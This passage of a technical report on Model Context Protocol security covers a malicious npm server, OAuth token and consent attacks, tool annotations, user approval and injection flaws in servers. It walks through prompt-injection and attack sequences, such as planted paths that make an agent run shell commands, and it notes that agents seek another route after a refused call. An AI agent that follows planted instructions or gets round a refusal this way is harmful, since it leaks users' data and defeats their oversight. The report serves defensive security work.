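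### From package to installed server

A local MCP server usually starts as source code on a site such as GitHub. The developer builds a package from the code and uploads it to a package registry such as npm. Directories of MCP servers then help users find it. Huang and colleagues counted more than 18,000 servers on one of these, MCP Market. To install the server, the user copies a few lines into the host's configuration file:

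```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "email": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "example-mail-mcp"]
    }
  }
}
```

When the host starts, `npx` downloads the package if necessary and runs it with the user's permissions. The `-y` option skips the installation prompt.

An attacker can exploit any of these steps. The package may contain code that isn't in the public source, the directory may list an imitation, or a new release may differ from the one the user tried. The configuration above doesn't specify a version, so it may install a release that nobody in the user's company has examined. Users of a remote server have no package to examine, and the operator can change the code at any time.

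#### One added line in `postmark-mcp`

In September 2025, the security firm Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Postmark, an email delivery service, maintains an official MCP server on GitHub. A developer with no stated connection to the company copied the server's code and published it on npm as `postmark-mcp`. According to Koi, the first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every outgoing email to the developer's address.

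Koi's researchers found the line after the company's monitoring software flagged a change in behaviour between the two versions. They contacted the developer, who didn't reply but deleted the package from npm.

The attack changed the server's code and didn't use a poisoned description. The model could read an accurate definition, call the right tool and supply the correct recipient, and the server would add the extra address afterwards. A model more resistant to poisoned descriptions would not have prevented this, nor would showing the definitions, scanning them or pinning their hashes.

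Pinning the package's version would have protected anyone who had already installed 1.0.15, but a new user could have pinned 1.0.16. A signature check would have helped if the client had required Postmark's own key, because the developer could have signed the package with a personal key. Koi notes that he used his real name and had a record of legitimate projects.

Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected, assuming that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. At 10 to 50 emails a day each, 3,000 to 15,000 emails would be copied every day. Koi calls these figures a guess and didn't identify any victims.

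Other accounts suggest a shorter and smaller incident. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If so, all 15 harmless versions appeared within about two days, which leaves little time for the long period of trust Koi describes. The email company Paubox counts 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared.

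That total includes downloads of the harmless versions, and npm's counts are only a rough guide to installations. If 20% of the downloads had been active installations, there would have been about 330, including some that never received version 1.0.16. The number that did was therefore probably no more than a few hundred and may have been much lower.

#### What a registry can check

Li and colleagues note that MCP has no unified security review for the public marketplaces where developers publish tools. A registry or directory could at least check that a publisher has the right to use a company's name. This would stop imitations such as `postmark-mcp` if users installed only from registries that make the check.

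Reviewers could also read or scan the definitions for poisoning and interference, but this check would have the same weaknesses as any other scan. They would miss later changes unless they examined every release. For a remote server, a registry can fetch the definitions again periodically, but it can't inspect the code, and a dishonest operator could send the registry a harmless list and users a malicious one.

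Koi warned that installed copies of `postmark-mcp` would keep forwarding email after the developer deleted the package from the registry. It advised users to uninstall the package and replace any passwords or keys they had sent by email. On 26 September, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, listed the package as malicious from version 1.0.16. Companies that check their installed software against that database could then find any remaining copies.

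## Permissions, access tokens and user approval

An attacker who takes over an agent through a review or a tool definition can use only the permissions the agent already has, so the damage depends on which credentials the agent holds and what they allow.

Whose authority an MCP server acts with depends on how it gets its credentials. A local server normally reads them from its environment, the settings the host passes to it at startup. If a user pastes a storage company's API key into the host's configuration file, every call the server makes with that key counts as the user's and carries all the key's permissions. A remote server has to find out whose request it is handling. Some remote servers accept a fixed key, and others use a single account belonging to the operator, so the storage company treats all requests as coming from the same customer. MCP's own, optional method is OAuth, a standard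 that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without revealing the password.

### From consent screen to token

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a folder called "Kitchen renovation", which they keep with a storage company that runs a remote MCP server. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the exchange starts with a refusal. The client calls the server without a token, and the server answers:

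```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer scope="files:read",
  resource_metadata="https://mcp.files.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
```

The `scope` value is the permission this request needs. The document at the `resource_metadata` address identifies the authorization server, the program that logs users in and issues tokens. This server may belong to the storage company or to a separate identity provider.

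The client also needs an ID, so that the authorization server can show the user which application is requesting access. The application's developer may have registered for an ID in advance. Otherwise, the ID can be the web address of a Client ID Metadata Document, in which the developer describes the application. In an older method, dynamic client registration, the server gives a new ID to any program that requests one.

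The client then opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser and passes it these values, among others:

```
client_id      = https://app.example/client.json
redirect_uri   = http://localhost:8123/callback
scope          = files:read
resource       = https://mcp.files.example
code_challenge = (hash of a secret that the client keeps)
```

The user logs in and sees a consent screen with a message such as "Example App wants to read your files". If the user approves, the authorization server sends the browser to the redirect address with a short-lived code. To exchange this code for an access token, the client must supply the secret whose hash it sent earlier. This technique, called PKCE, prevents a thief who intercepts only the code from redeeming it.

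Some tokens are random strings, while others decode to something like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.files.example",
  "sub": "user_71",
  "aud": "https://mcp.files.example",
  "scope": "files:read",
  "exp": 1796414400
}
```

The token's audience, `aud`, is the server the authorization server issued it for. The scope is what the holder may do on that server. The other fields give the issuer, the user and the expiry time. The client sends the token with every request, and the MCP server must check that it is the token's audience.

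The token contains no details of the one task the user requested, and it permits a whole class of operations until it expires.

### One folder, two tokens

The scope `files:read` doesn't name a folder, but the storage company could let the user pick one on the consent screen and then enforce that choice. If an attacker has planted instructions in a document in that folder, such as a builder's quote, and the model follows them, this token would let the model do less than one for `files:*`, which permits every operation on every file.

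| Attacker's aim | `files:read`, one folder | `files:*` |
|---|---|---|
| Distort the summary | Possible | Possible |
| Have the agent read the renovation documents | Possible | Possible |
| Have it read tax returns in another folder | Service refuses | Possible |
| Change or delete files | Service refuses | Possible |
| Publish files through a sharing link | Service refuses | Possible, if the service has such links |

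The main advantage of narrow scopes is that the refusals don't depend on the model's judgement. A narrow token can still do harm, though. If another connected server can send email, the agent can still leak the builder's quote. With `files:*`, the attacker doesn't need that other server, because the agent can leak the data through a sharing link. The storage account alone then provides all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

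A thief who copies an agent's access token from a log gets the agent's permissions without having to trick a model. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore recommends short-lived tokens, which limit how long a thief can use those permissions but don't reduce the permissions themselves.

Developers often request more permissions than their software needs. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of email summarisers that can also send and delete mail. It adds that servers request new scopes as they gain features but never give up the old ones. Sometimes the service offers no narrower scope. A storage company, for example, may offer access to all files but not to a single folder. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined 62 applications from Google's marketplace, which were not MCP servers, and found that most requested more privileges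 than their tasks required. This was partly because Google's scopes were too coarse, so applications had to fetch raw data and filter it themselves.

### Minimal scopes, except when the server names none

Under MCP's guidance, clients should start with few permissions and add more when a task needs them. If the user later tells the agent to save the summary in the folder, the server returns a 403 error that names the missing permission, `files:write`. The client sends the user back to the consent screen and then repeats the request, a process called step-up authorization.

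The procedure depends on the server naming the required scope, which the specification recommends but doesn't require. When the first refusal contains no scope, clients should request every scope in `scopes_supported`, a list the server publishes. If that list contains `files:read`, `files:write`, `files:delete` and `files:share`, a user who only wants a folder summarised sees a consent screen with all four.

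Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains why a general-purpose client requests the full list of scopes. The client connects to servers its developers have never heard of, so it can't know what `files:share` means at a particular company or whether writing a summary requires it. Requesting the full list leaves the choice to the authorization server and the user, and avoids repeated interruptions.

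But the same document describes an attack that begins this way. A server lists all its scopes, the client requests them all, and an attacker who obtains the token can use every one. The document also warns that people abandon consent dialogs that list too many permissions. The user may know even less than the client about which scopes a summary needs, and many consent screens offer no way to accept only some of them.

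The maintainers respond that `scopes_supported` should contain only the minimum for basic functions, and they call publishing every scope there a common mistake. If servers comply, the fallback is reasonable. But it applies only to servers that have already left out the recommended scope, and their developers seem the least likely to have trimmed the list. A developer who hasn't read the guidance will also take "supported" in the field's name to mean every scope. A more cautious fallback would omit the scope from the request and let the authorization server choose a default. The specification already has clients do this when a server publishes no list.

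The July 2026 revision kept the fallback from the November 2025 specification but clarified step-up authorization. Clients should now request the new scope together with all those they requested before, so that an agent doesn't lose permission to read files when it gets permission to save them. But this means permissions only accumulate. A user who once let the agent delete a duplicate may find that every later token can also delete files.

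### Four ways to misuse a valid login

Narrow scopes don't help if an attacker can obtain a token or get a server to accept the wrong one. MCP's security guidance describes several such failures. Three of them occur between programs before the model reads anything, so a better model wouldn't prevent them.

#### The proxy as confused deputy

Many MCP servers are proxies for another company's API. Suppose a small firm runs an MCP server in front of the storage company. The storage company knows the proxy by one fixed client ID, whichever AI application is using it, while the proxy lets applications register themselves. The attack goes like this:

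1. The user connects an honest AI application and approves the proxy on the storage company's consent screen. The storage company puts a cookie in the user's browser to remember the approval.
2. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives the attacker's own website as its redirect address.
3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts an authorization for the new client.
4. The user clicks. The storage company sees the proxy's familiar ID and the cookie, and skips the consent screen.
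5. The storage company sends its code to the proxy, which creates a code of its own for the new client and sends that to the attacker's website.
6. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can now use the proxy as the user.

The proxy is the confused deputy, because it acts for somebody the user never approved, using the access the user gave it. PKCE doesn't stop this, since the attacker started the authorization and so has the secret.

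The proxy must ask for consent itself, separately for each client and before it contacts the storage company. Its consent page must show the client's name, the scopes and the redirect address. The proxy must also require the redirect address to match the registered one exactly, and must not set the cookie that tracks the login until the user approves.

The July revision deprecated dynamic client registration, on which the second step depends, in favour of Client ID Metadata Documents. Authorization servers that don't support the newer method can keep the old one for now. A metadata document shows who controls a web domain, but not which program is listening on the user's computer. A malicious local program can present a well-known application's document and collect the authorization code at a `localhost` address. Authorization servers must therefore display the redirect address's host name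 clearly, and should warn users when a client has only `localhost` addresses.

#### Token passthrough

Suppose the user's employer uses one authorization server for both its file service and a lunch-ordering service, and an attacker controls the lunch service. When the user logs in to order lunch, the attacker receives a valid token with the lunch service as its audience and presents it to the file service's MCP server. If the server checks only the token's signature and expiry, it lets the attacker in.

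Some servers also forward the client's token unchanged to the API behind them, which is token passthrough in the strict sense. The API may treat the token as already checked by the MCP server, and its logs may show the wrong program as the source of the request. An attacker with a stolen token can use such a server as a relay to the API.

An MCP server must reject any token that wasn't issued for that server, and must never pass the client's token on. To call another API, it obtains a separate token for that API. Clients must put the server's address in the `resource` field when they request a token, so that the authorization server can set the token's audience. This works only if the authorization server supports the field. The audience rules date from the June 2025 specification, and the July 2026 revision kept them.

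#### Mix-up between authorization servers

An ordinary application may use one authorization server, but an MCP client uses many, and an attacker may run one of them. In one attack, the user connects to the attacker's MCP server, and the client begins a login at the attacker's authorization server. That server redirects the browser to a storage company's legitimate authorization server. The user recognises the storage company and approves the request. The legitimate server returns a code, but the client treats it as coming from the attacker's server and sends it there to exchange it for an access token. The attacker then redeems the code at the storage company.

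PKCE fails here as well, because the client sends its secret along with the code. Before opening the browser, the client must record which authorization server should respond. The response can include an `iss` value that identifies the server that sent it. The client must compare this value with its record and discard the code if the two don't match exactly.

The clearest tightening in the July revision concerns `iss`, the value that identifies which authorization server issued a response. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* requires clients to validate `iss` whenever it is present, but only advises authorization servers to send it. If a server has announced that it sends `iss` but leaves it out, the client rejects the response. If `iss` is missing and the server never announced it, the client proceeds without the check, so users of older authorization servers are still exposed. The maintainers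 expect a later revision to make `iss` mandatory. They have also made explicit that a client must store its own credentials by issuer, never use them with another authorization server, and register again if an MCP server switches to a different authorization server.

#### Stolen state handles

If a server doesn't check who owns a state handle, such as the coffee shop's `basket_id`, anyone who presents the handle can open the work saved under it. Checking that the caller has logged in isn't enough, because an attacker who guesses or steals another user's handle may have a valid token of their own.

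Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) calls a handle "a name, not a capability," so the server must not treat possession of one as proof of identity. It should store each handle with the user's ID, take that ID from the verified token rather than from the tool's arguments, and refuse requests from anyone else.

The July revision removed protocol sessions, so attackers can now target handles instead of session IDs. The client kept the session ID in a header that the model never saw, but handles are in the model's context, so a prompt injection might get the model to reveal one. A stolen handle is useless if the server checks that whoever presents it owns it.

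### How servers handle credentials

These requirements apply only to servers that implement authorization, and many do not. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified 7,973 live remote servers in May 2026 through two search engines that index internet-connected machines. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without authentication, 29.00% used a fixed token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth.

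Some servers, such as a public weather service, have nothing to protect and don't need authentication. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations. But one let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records in a company's internal customer database, including names, phone numbers and addresses. The search engines also miss servers on private networks, so the shares describe only publicly visible servers. A later study, *Exposed by Design* (2026), found no OAuth on 380 of the 414 internet-facing servers it audited.

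Servers with OAuth had problems too. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. The most common were:

- 114 servers let an anonymous client register any redirect address, which is what the attacker does in the second step of the proxy attack.
- 81 accepted a login without PKCE or with a weaker version of it.
- 72 failed to show the redirect address on the consent page.

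The "every server" result comes from a selected sample. Zhou and colleagues started with 2,428 servers that used OAuth and kept the 1,118 that supported dynamic registration, the most troublesome feature. They then removed duplicates and servers they couldn't test, including 316 with strict corporate access controls, so the sample leaves out some of the best-protected servers. The remaining 119 are about 5% of the original group. The result shows that these flaws are common in servers open to any client, but it doesn't give a rate for OAuth servers in general. An attacker who finds an open registration endpoint also still has to get a user to follow a link. Even so, the researchers obtained nine entries in the public register of software vulnerabilities, and some of the flaws allowed account takeover. The measurements predate the July revision, so we can't tell from them whether it helped.

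Servers can also mishandle the credentials they keep after a user logs in. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,137 MCP servers and judged 2,846 of them (46.4%) insecure, because they lacked authorization or because they saved one approval and reused it for later calls without checking who was calling. In the second case, if a user approves access for one application, any other program that can reach the server gets that access too. The service the server connects to, such as a storage company, can't detect this because both programs' requests arrive with the server's credentials.

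The risk depends on who can reach the server. When a host starts a local server over stdio, normally only that host can talk to it, so a saved login does little harm, but the same code is dangerous on a network port. The 46.4% is therefore better evidence of a widespread programming habit than of the number of servers an outsider could exploit. The researchers separately examined 87 popular MCP projects and found eight with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely.

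### Hints about what a tool does

A token can allow both harmless and destructive operations, so the host needs some way to tell which calls deserve a question to the user. MCP's tool annotations are meant to help. A tool definition can include four of these yes-or-no hints:

| Hint | What "true" claims | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | true |
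| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside parties or content | true |

The hints default to the riskiest values, so if the storage company leaves out all four, a host that follows the defaults will treat `read_file` as a tool that may delete data and contact external systems. An honest developer who wants fewer approval prompts has to declare the tool read-only. WebMCP's `consequentialHint` has the opposite default, so a purchase tool appears inconsequential if its developer forgets to set the hint.

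In MCP, however, a malicious server can set `"readOnlyHint": true` on a tool that deletes files. The host receives the tool's definition but not its code. If the host skips confirmation for read-only tools, the user has no chance to object before the tool runs.

When MCP's maintainers first discussed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it can't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call annotations hints, treat them as untrusted by default and leave the rest to each client. According to a Model Context Protocol blog post on the subject, most clients trust any server the user has installed. That is a weak test, because users installed the malicious `postmark-mcp` server themselves.

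Annotations are still useful when one company runs both the host and the server, because the company has no reason to deceive itself. They can also prevent accidents, such as an agent picking `delete_file` when the user wanted to tidy up. An interest group with members from GitHub, OpenAI and other companies is considering further annotations, including some for tool results, but it can only make recommendations.

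A host could instead classify tools itself. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a Claude model classify tools by consequences such as spending, sending and deleting. On 100 tools it hadn't seen before, many chosen because they were ambiguous or high-stakes, the model agreed with human annotators on the main action in 90% of cases and on the exact set of actions in 69%. This approach saves honest developers from writing hints, but it doesn't detect dishonest ones, because the model relies on the name, description and schema supplied by the same server.

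### What user approval can and cannot catch

The user is often the last check before a tool call. MCP's specification recommends but doesn't require that a person always be able to refuse a call and that hosts show its arguments before making it. Unlike a scope, which the service enforces whatever the agent does, an approval prompt appears only if the host's developer built one and the user hasn't switched it off.

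Yan's main experiment tested how well people handle such prompts. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action individually. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions. The third group set rules in advance for four kinds of consequence, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

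The group that set its own rules did worst. Its block rate for excessive actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group asked to approve each action, and 14.5 points lower than the model's. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

The figures also allow a rough estimate for individual approval. At four rules each, 140 rules means 35 participants, who together faced 245 excessive actions (seven each). If 148 of these went ahead, the group blocked about 40%. Adding 20 points suggests that people asked to approve each action blocked about 60%, with only 18 prompts to answer.

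Participants who set rules saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but approved more of the excessive actions. This casts some doubt on the idea that fewer prompts will make people more careful. The three designs differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. Perhaps people who had set rules assumed that the system had already filtered out anything alarming. Not every approval was necessarily an error, since some participants may have liked what the agent proposed. The actions were also simulated, and nobody lost anything.

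#### Approval fatigue

The usual explanation for careless approval is fatigue, and many users' accounts support it. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents damaging files and traced 105 partly to the user's review. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Answering 300 prompts at five seconds each would take 25 minutes.

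These reports include only cases that went wrong, so they don't show how risky automatic approval is. They also don't establish that people read each prompt less closely as the number of prompts grows. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a November study of developers, still treats this as a hypothesis for others to test, and Yan's experiment is too short to settle it. Fatigue is very likely real, but nobody seems to have measured how quickly it sets in when people use agents, or whether a prompt every ten minutes would avoid it.

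#### Prompts that don't say enough

An alert user can also make a bad decision when the prompt leaves out important information. In 31 of the file-damage reports, the user had approved a command, but the prompt didn't show what it would do. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks like routine installation, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that prompts in actual products mostly show a raw command on a single line.

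For the kitchen folder, users can answer "Let anyone with the link read Builder's quote.pdf?" because it names the file and who could read it, while "Allow `share_file`?" gives them almost no information. But better wording won't help when every step looks normal. In the GitHub attack, the user would have had to notice that the private repositories had nothing to do with the issue.

*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way to do a task after a call is refused. An agent that isn't allowed to share a file might try to email it instead, and the user then has to recognise that both requests would have the same result. Checkpoints that let the user undo an action reduce the need to catch every problem beforehand, but they can't undo a sent email.

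#### Removing the tools instead of asking

A user can avoid many of these decisions by giving the agent read-only access. GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode, and the blog post on annotations reports that about 17% of users enable it. The post doesn't include the counting method or the period covered. The low figure suggests that most users won't turn on an optional restriction, though this isn't necessarily careless, because many people connect GitHub specifically so that an agent can write code and open pull requests. In Invariant Labs' attack on the Pacman repository, read-only mode would have let the agent read the private projects but not publish them in a pull request.

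## Software flaws in servers and clients

A server can check every scope correctly and still have a bug that lets an attacker run programs on it. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a training guide for security testers, describes an MCP server as a web API with the same weaknesses as any other. Three old ones keep turning up in MCP servers:

- In command injection, the server puts an argument into a command line, and part of the argument runs as a command.
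- In path traversal, an argument that should name a file in one folder leads to a file somewhere else.
- In server-side request forgery (SSRF), the attacker gets the server to fetch an address that the attacker can't reach, such as a page on a company's internal network.

In an ordinary web application, the attacker sends the hostile value directly to the program. With MCP, a language model normally writes the arguments, so an attacker can reach the bug by getting text into the model's context. This exposes even a local server that accepts no network connections.

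A remote server faces both kinds of attack. It answers any client, as PortSwigger points out, so an attacker can skip the model and send `tools/call` directly. If the coffee shop leaves its refund tool out of the list that customers receive, a customer who guesses the tool's name can still call it unless the server also checks permissions when it receives the call.

### One argument, from text to shell

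Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, found a command injection flaw in Bytebot, an open-source agent that operates a desktop inside a container, an environment partly isolated from the rest of the computer. Bytebot's MCP server has 16 tools, one of which writes a file to a path that the model supplies. An attack could go like this:

1. The attacker writes a document with a plausible reason for saving a file, and specifies the path. The path contains a quotation mark followed by a command.
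2. The agent reads the document, and the model copies the path into a call to the file-writing tool.
3. The client sends the call. The tool's schema requires the path to be a string, and it is one.
4. The server inserts the path between quotation marks in a command line and passes the line to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The shell takes the attacker's quotation mark as the end of the path and runs the rest as a separate command.

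Bytebot's command line starts with `sudo`, which gives it administrator rights, so the attacker's command would have full control of the container.

The mistake is the same as in SQL injection, and so is the remedy. A simplified Python version shows the difference:

```python
# Unsafe: the shell interprets the whole line, including the path
subprocess.run(f'sudo cp upload.tmp "{path}"', shell=True)

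# Safer: no shell, and the path is one argument whatever it contains
subprocess.run(["sudo", "cp", "upload.tmp", path])
```

The second version doesn't prevent path traversal, because the path could still lead to a system file. The server also has to work out the absolute path and check that it lies in an allowed folder. Another flawed server, lanhu-mcp, has a tool that extracts a project number from a web address and uses it in a file path. The developer didn't check that the extracted value was a number, so an attacker could use it to point the path outside the intended folder.

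Unlike a web form, a model may change the attacker's value before it reaches the server. In tests on lanhu-mcp, the agent at first replaced the hostile value with an ordinary project number. On another server, context-sync, the agent kept neutralising the quotation marks, and Sun and colleagues' program needed eight rounds of rewriting to get a command through. These changes stop careless attacks, but they may also hide the bug from developers who test their servers through a model, because those developers will mostly see well-formed arguments.

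### A search of 39,884 repositories

VIPER-MCP, the program that found these flaws, works in two phases. It first traces data through a server's source code, from the tools' parameters to any of 367 functions that can run commands, fetch addresses or open files. If it finds a route without an adequate check, it identifies the tool where the route begins.

In the second phase, a language model writes four prompts in different styles, and an agent tries each on a running copy of the server. Monitoring code in the server records whether the hostile value reaches the dangerous function. If the agent chose the wrong tool, VIPER-MCP rewrites the story around the request. If the agent chose the right tool but the value didn't arrive intact, VIPER-MCP rewrites the value.

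Sun and colleagues ran VIPER-MCP on 39,884 open-source MCP server repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had received entries in the public register of vulnerabilities. They counted a flaw only if the attack had an observable effect. The result, about one flaw per 376 repositories, is a minimum because VIPER-MCP covers only three types of flaw in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and can confirm one only if the server runs in the test environment. It ignores tools that are meant to run arbitrary commands, because running a command through them is not a bug.

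The agent received the hostile text as its prompt. An attacker who plants the same text in a web page would also have to overcome the model's resistance to prompt injection, so the 106 flaws are real but may not be easy to exploit from outside.

Sun and colleagues also tested VIPER-MCP on 130 servers with known flaws. It triggered the flaws in 120, for a reported miss rate of 7.7%. However, VIPER-MCP had itself discovered the flaws in 67 of the 130. If it triggered all of those again, it missed 10 of the other 63, or about 16%. Two existing scanners did much worse. Cisco's, which judges tools largely by their descriptions, found 35 of the 130 and wrongly flagged 32 of 130 harmless servers. A tool with an accurate description can still have unsafe code, so a scanner that doesn't examine the code will miss many of these bugs.

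The choice of model for the agent made little difference. With GPT-5.4-mini writing the attacks, VIPER-MCP triggered flaws in 83 to 88 of the 130 servers across the five models tested. All five were small or older models, and the latest ones may refuse more often. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to write the attacks instead, it usually refused, so VIPER-MCP triggered flaws in at most two servers.

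### Servers on the public internet

The July 2026 survey *Exposed by Design* looked for flaws in running servers instead of source code. It cites more than 21,000 detectable MCP servers, but its author, an independent researcher, audited only 414:

| Step | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Censys search, May 2026 | About 21,000 | Results that looked like MCP services |
| Largest of four July scans | 4,110 | Candidate addresses from 11 sources |
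| Confirmed in any scan | 640 | Servers that completed an MCP handshake |
| Audited | 414 | Servers that went through the full set of tests |

The survey drew on 11 sources, including Censys, a search engine for internet-connected machines. Its software collected at most 500 results from each query, so the survey did not start with 21,000 servers. The handshake then eliminated addresses that were dead, weren't MCP servers or demanded a login. The survey also excluded 226 confirmed servers because they rejected the test messages, sent malformed replies or had gone offline.

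Even the total is uncertain. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) cites a Censys count of 12,520 from late April, days before the search that returned 21,000. The two searches probably used different criteria.

The audit found 68 reportable vulnerabilities, including an SQL injection in a document search tool. The author checked these by hand, and 19 were public when the paper appeared. One server can have several flaws, so dividing 68 by 414 would not give the share of vulnerable servers. The automated tests flagged command injection on 38 servers and request forgery on 29, but the author has not yet measured their false alarm rate.

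Of the audited servers, 91.8% lacked OAuth, but the rate for servers in general is probably lower because the selection favoured servers that let strangers connect. Zhou and colleagues' larger sample from May implies a rate of about 70%. In the survey's third scan, only 106 of 464 servers (23%) offered tools without requiring a credential.

None of these rates covers local servers, which may be the majority, or servers on private networks. Many of the confirmed servers seem to have been temporary, since 193 of the 464 had disappeared three days later. More alarmingly, the 640 confirmed servers offered 687 tools for running shell commands without a login, so an attacker wouldn't need a bug to use them. The author identified these tools from their names and descriptions, and some may run in disposable test environments.

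An earlier study by Hasan and colleagues found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers and signs of tool poisoning in 5.5%. According to *Exposed by Design*, that study used static analysis, which examines code without running it. VIPER-MCP found a far lower rate, one flaw per 376 repositories, but it looked for fewer types of flaw and required a working attack for each. The 5.5% could include many false alarms, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how many developers are attackers. A different scanner, the simple one tested by Shaikh and Montaruli, wrongly flagged 7.2% of harmless definitions.

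### The dispute over start-up commands

To start a local server, the host runs a command from its configuration file, such as the `npx` command for the email server. MCP's software development kits (SDKs) run whatever command they receive. If the command starts something other than an MCP server, the application gets an error, but only after the command has run.

On 15 April 2026, the security firm OX Security called this a critical, systemic flaw in MCP's design. OX's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* claims that the flaw affects software with more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. Anthropic had told OX that the behaviour was expected. Anthropic rejected the report because an attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change", according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*.

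#### A user who installs a server

Anthropic's position makes sense for someone who installs a server on their own computer, because installing it means running somebody else's program. The SDK can't check whether a program is an MCP server without starting it, and a malicious program can behave like a legitimate server. Restricting the start-up command would not have stopped `postmark-mcp`, for example. The Model Context Protocol's security policy likewise doesn't count attacks between a client and a local server as SDK vulnerabilities, since both programs may run with the same privileges.

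This argument depends on the user seeing the command and agreeing to it. The security firm Cantina notes that MCP's own guidance treats setting up a local server as a code-execution risk that requires explicit consent. OX used a prompt injection from a website to make the built-in agent of Windsurf, a code editor, add a new server to the configuration file. Windsurf ran the command immediately, without showing the user what would change. OX calls this a zero-click attack, although the victim first had to copy a prompt from the attacker's site.

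OX also lists Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI as vulnerable, but Windsurf was the only editor where the attack needed no further action from the user. This difference suggests that the approval step matters and that the editor was at fault in Windsurf's case.

#### A service that accepts configuration from strangers

When a web service runs the command, the user who gives permission doesn't own the computer it runs on, so an attacker can submit a malicious configuration and approve it themselves.

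Letta, a platform for building agents, let users add remote MCP servers. Its web page didn't offer the option to add local servers, but the service behind the page accepted them. OX Security altered a request to specify a local server and ran commands on Letta's production machines. LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM, gave the session token needed for a similar attack to anyone who requested it. OX found more than 915 LangFlow installations on the public internet, but didn't say it had attacked them all.

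Anthropic's reply about file changes doesn't address these cases, but the cases don't prove OX's claim of a flaw in the protocol either. Any function that starts programs is dangerous if a developer passes it a stranger's input, and a web service can refuse to start local servers for its users. The SDKs could still have made the danger more obvious. OX has proposed, among other changes, a setting with "unsafe" in its name that developers must switch on before the SDK will run arbitrary commands. Honest developers would need to add one line of code.

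OX's other suggestion, a list of allowed commands, is safe only if it also fixes which arguments each command can take. Flowise, another agent-building tool, already allowed only certain programs and removed special characters. OX got past both protections in one step, because one of the allowed programs was `npx`, which has an option for running other commands.

The figure of 200,000 is OX's upper estimate of exposure. OX demonstrated the attack on six live platforms and helped get several projects fixed. However, its download total includes software in which only the computer's owner can choose the command. OX sells tools that detect this pattern. OX's April table listed ten affected products, three of them patched, and gave two of the products the same vulnerability number. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with local-server connections, but left developers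 responsible for securing them.

### Five organisations with the same request-forgery flaw

Request forgery is useful because a server can often reach systems that attackers can't. Cloud providers, for instance, run an internal metadata service that can give a machine's credentials to programs on that machine. If an MCP server on the machine has a tool that fetches any address, an attacker can try to use it to get the credentials.

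By October 2026, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had fixed flaws of this type in their MCP servers. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) takes most of its details from the account of Syed Anas Mohiuddin, the independent researcher who reported all five flaws.

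Google's case is the best documented. According to *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026) in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of Google's MCP Toolbox, and Google rated its severity 8.0 out of 10. The Toolbox cleaned up the path that a model supplied but followed redirects without checking where they led. An attacker could supply a path that made the legitimate site redirect the Toolbox to an internal address. Google's fix checks destinations against lists of allowed and blocked addresses. It also guards against DNS rebinding, in which a domain name leads to a harmless address during the check and an internal one during the request.

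JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched documents. One checked the site against a list of approved domains, but the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had copied the component from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the flaw came from JPMorgan's changes.

In May, Mohiuddin had predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all make this mistake, and he considers the five fixes a confirmation. They show that large organisations with security departments can make it. But he went looking for the flaw, and five cases don't give a rate without the number of servers he checked. They also don't show that MCP causes the flaw. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support*, which examines three more cases, calls request forgery an old web vulnerability in new packaging. MCP probably makes it more common mainly because so many tools fetch addresses.

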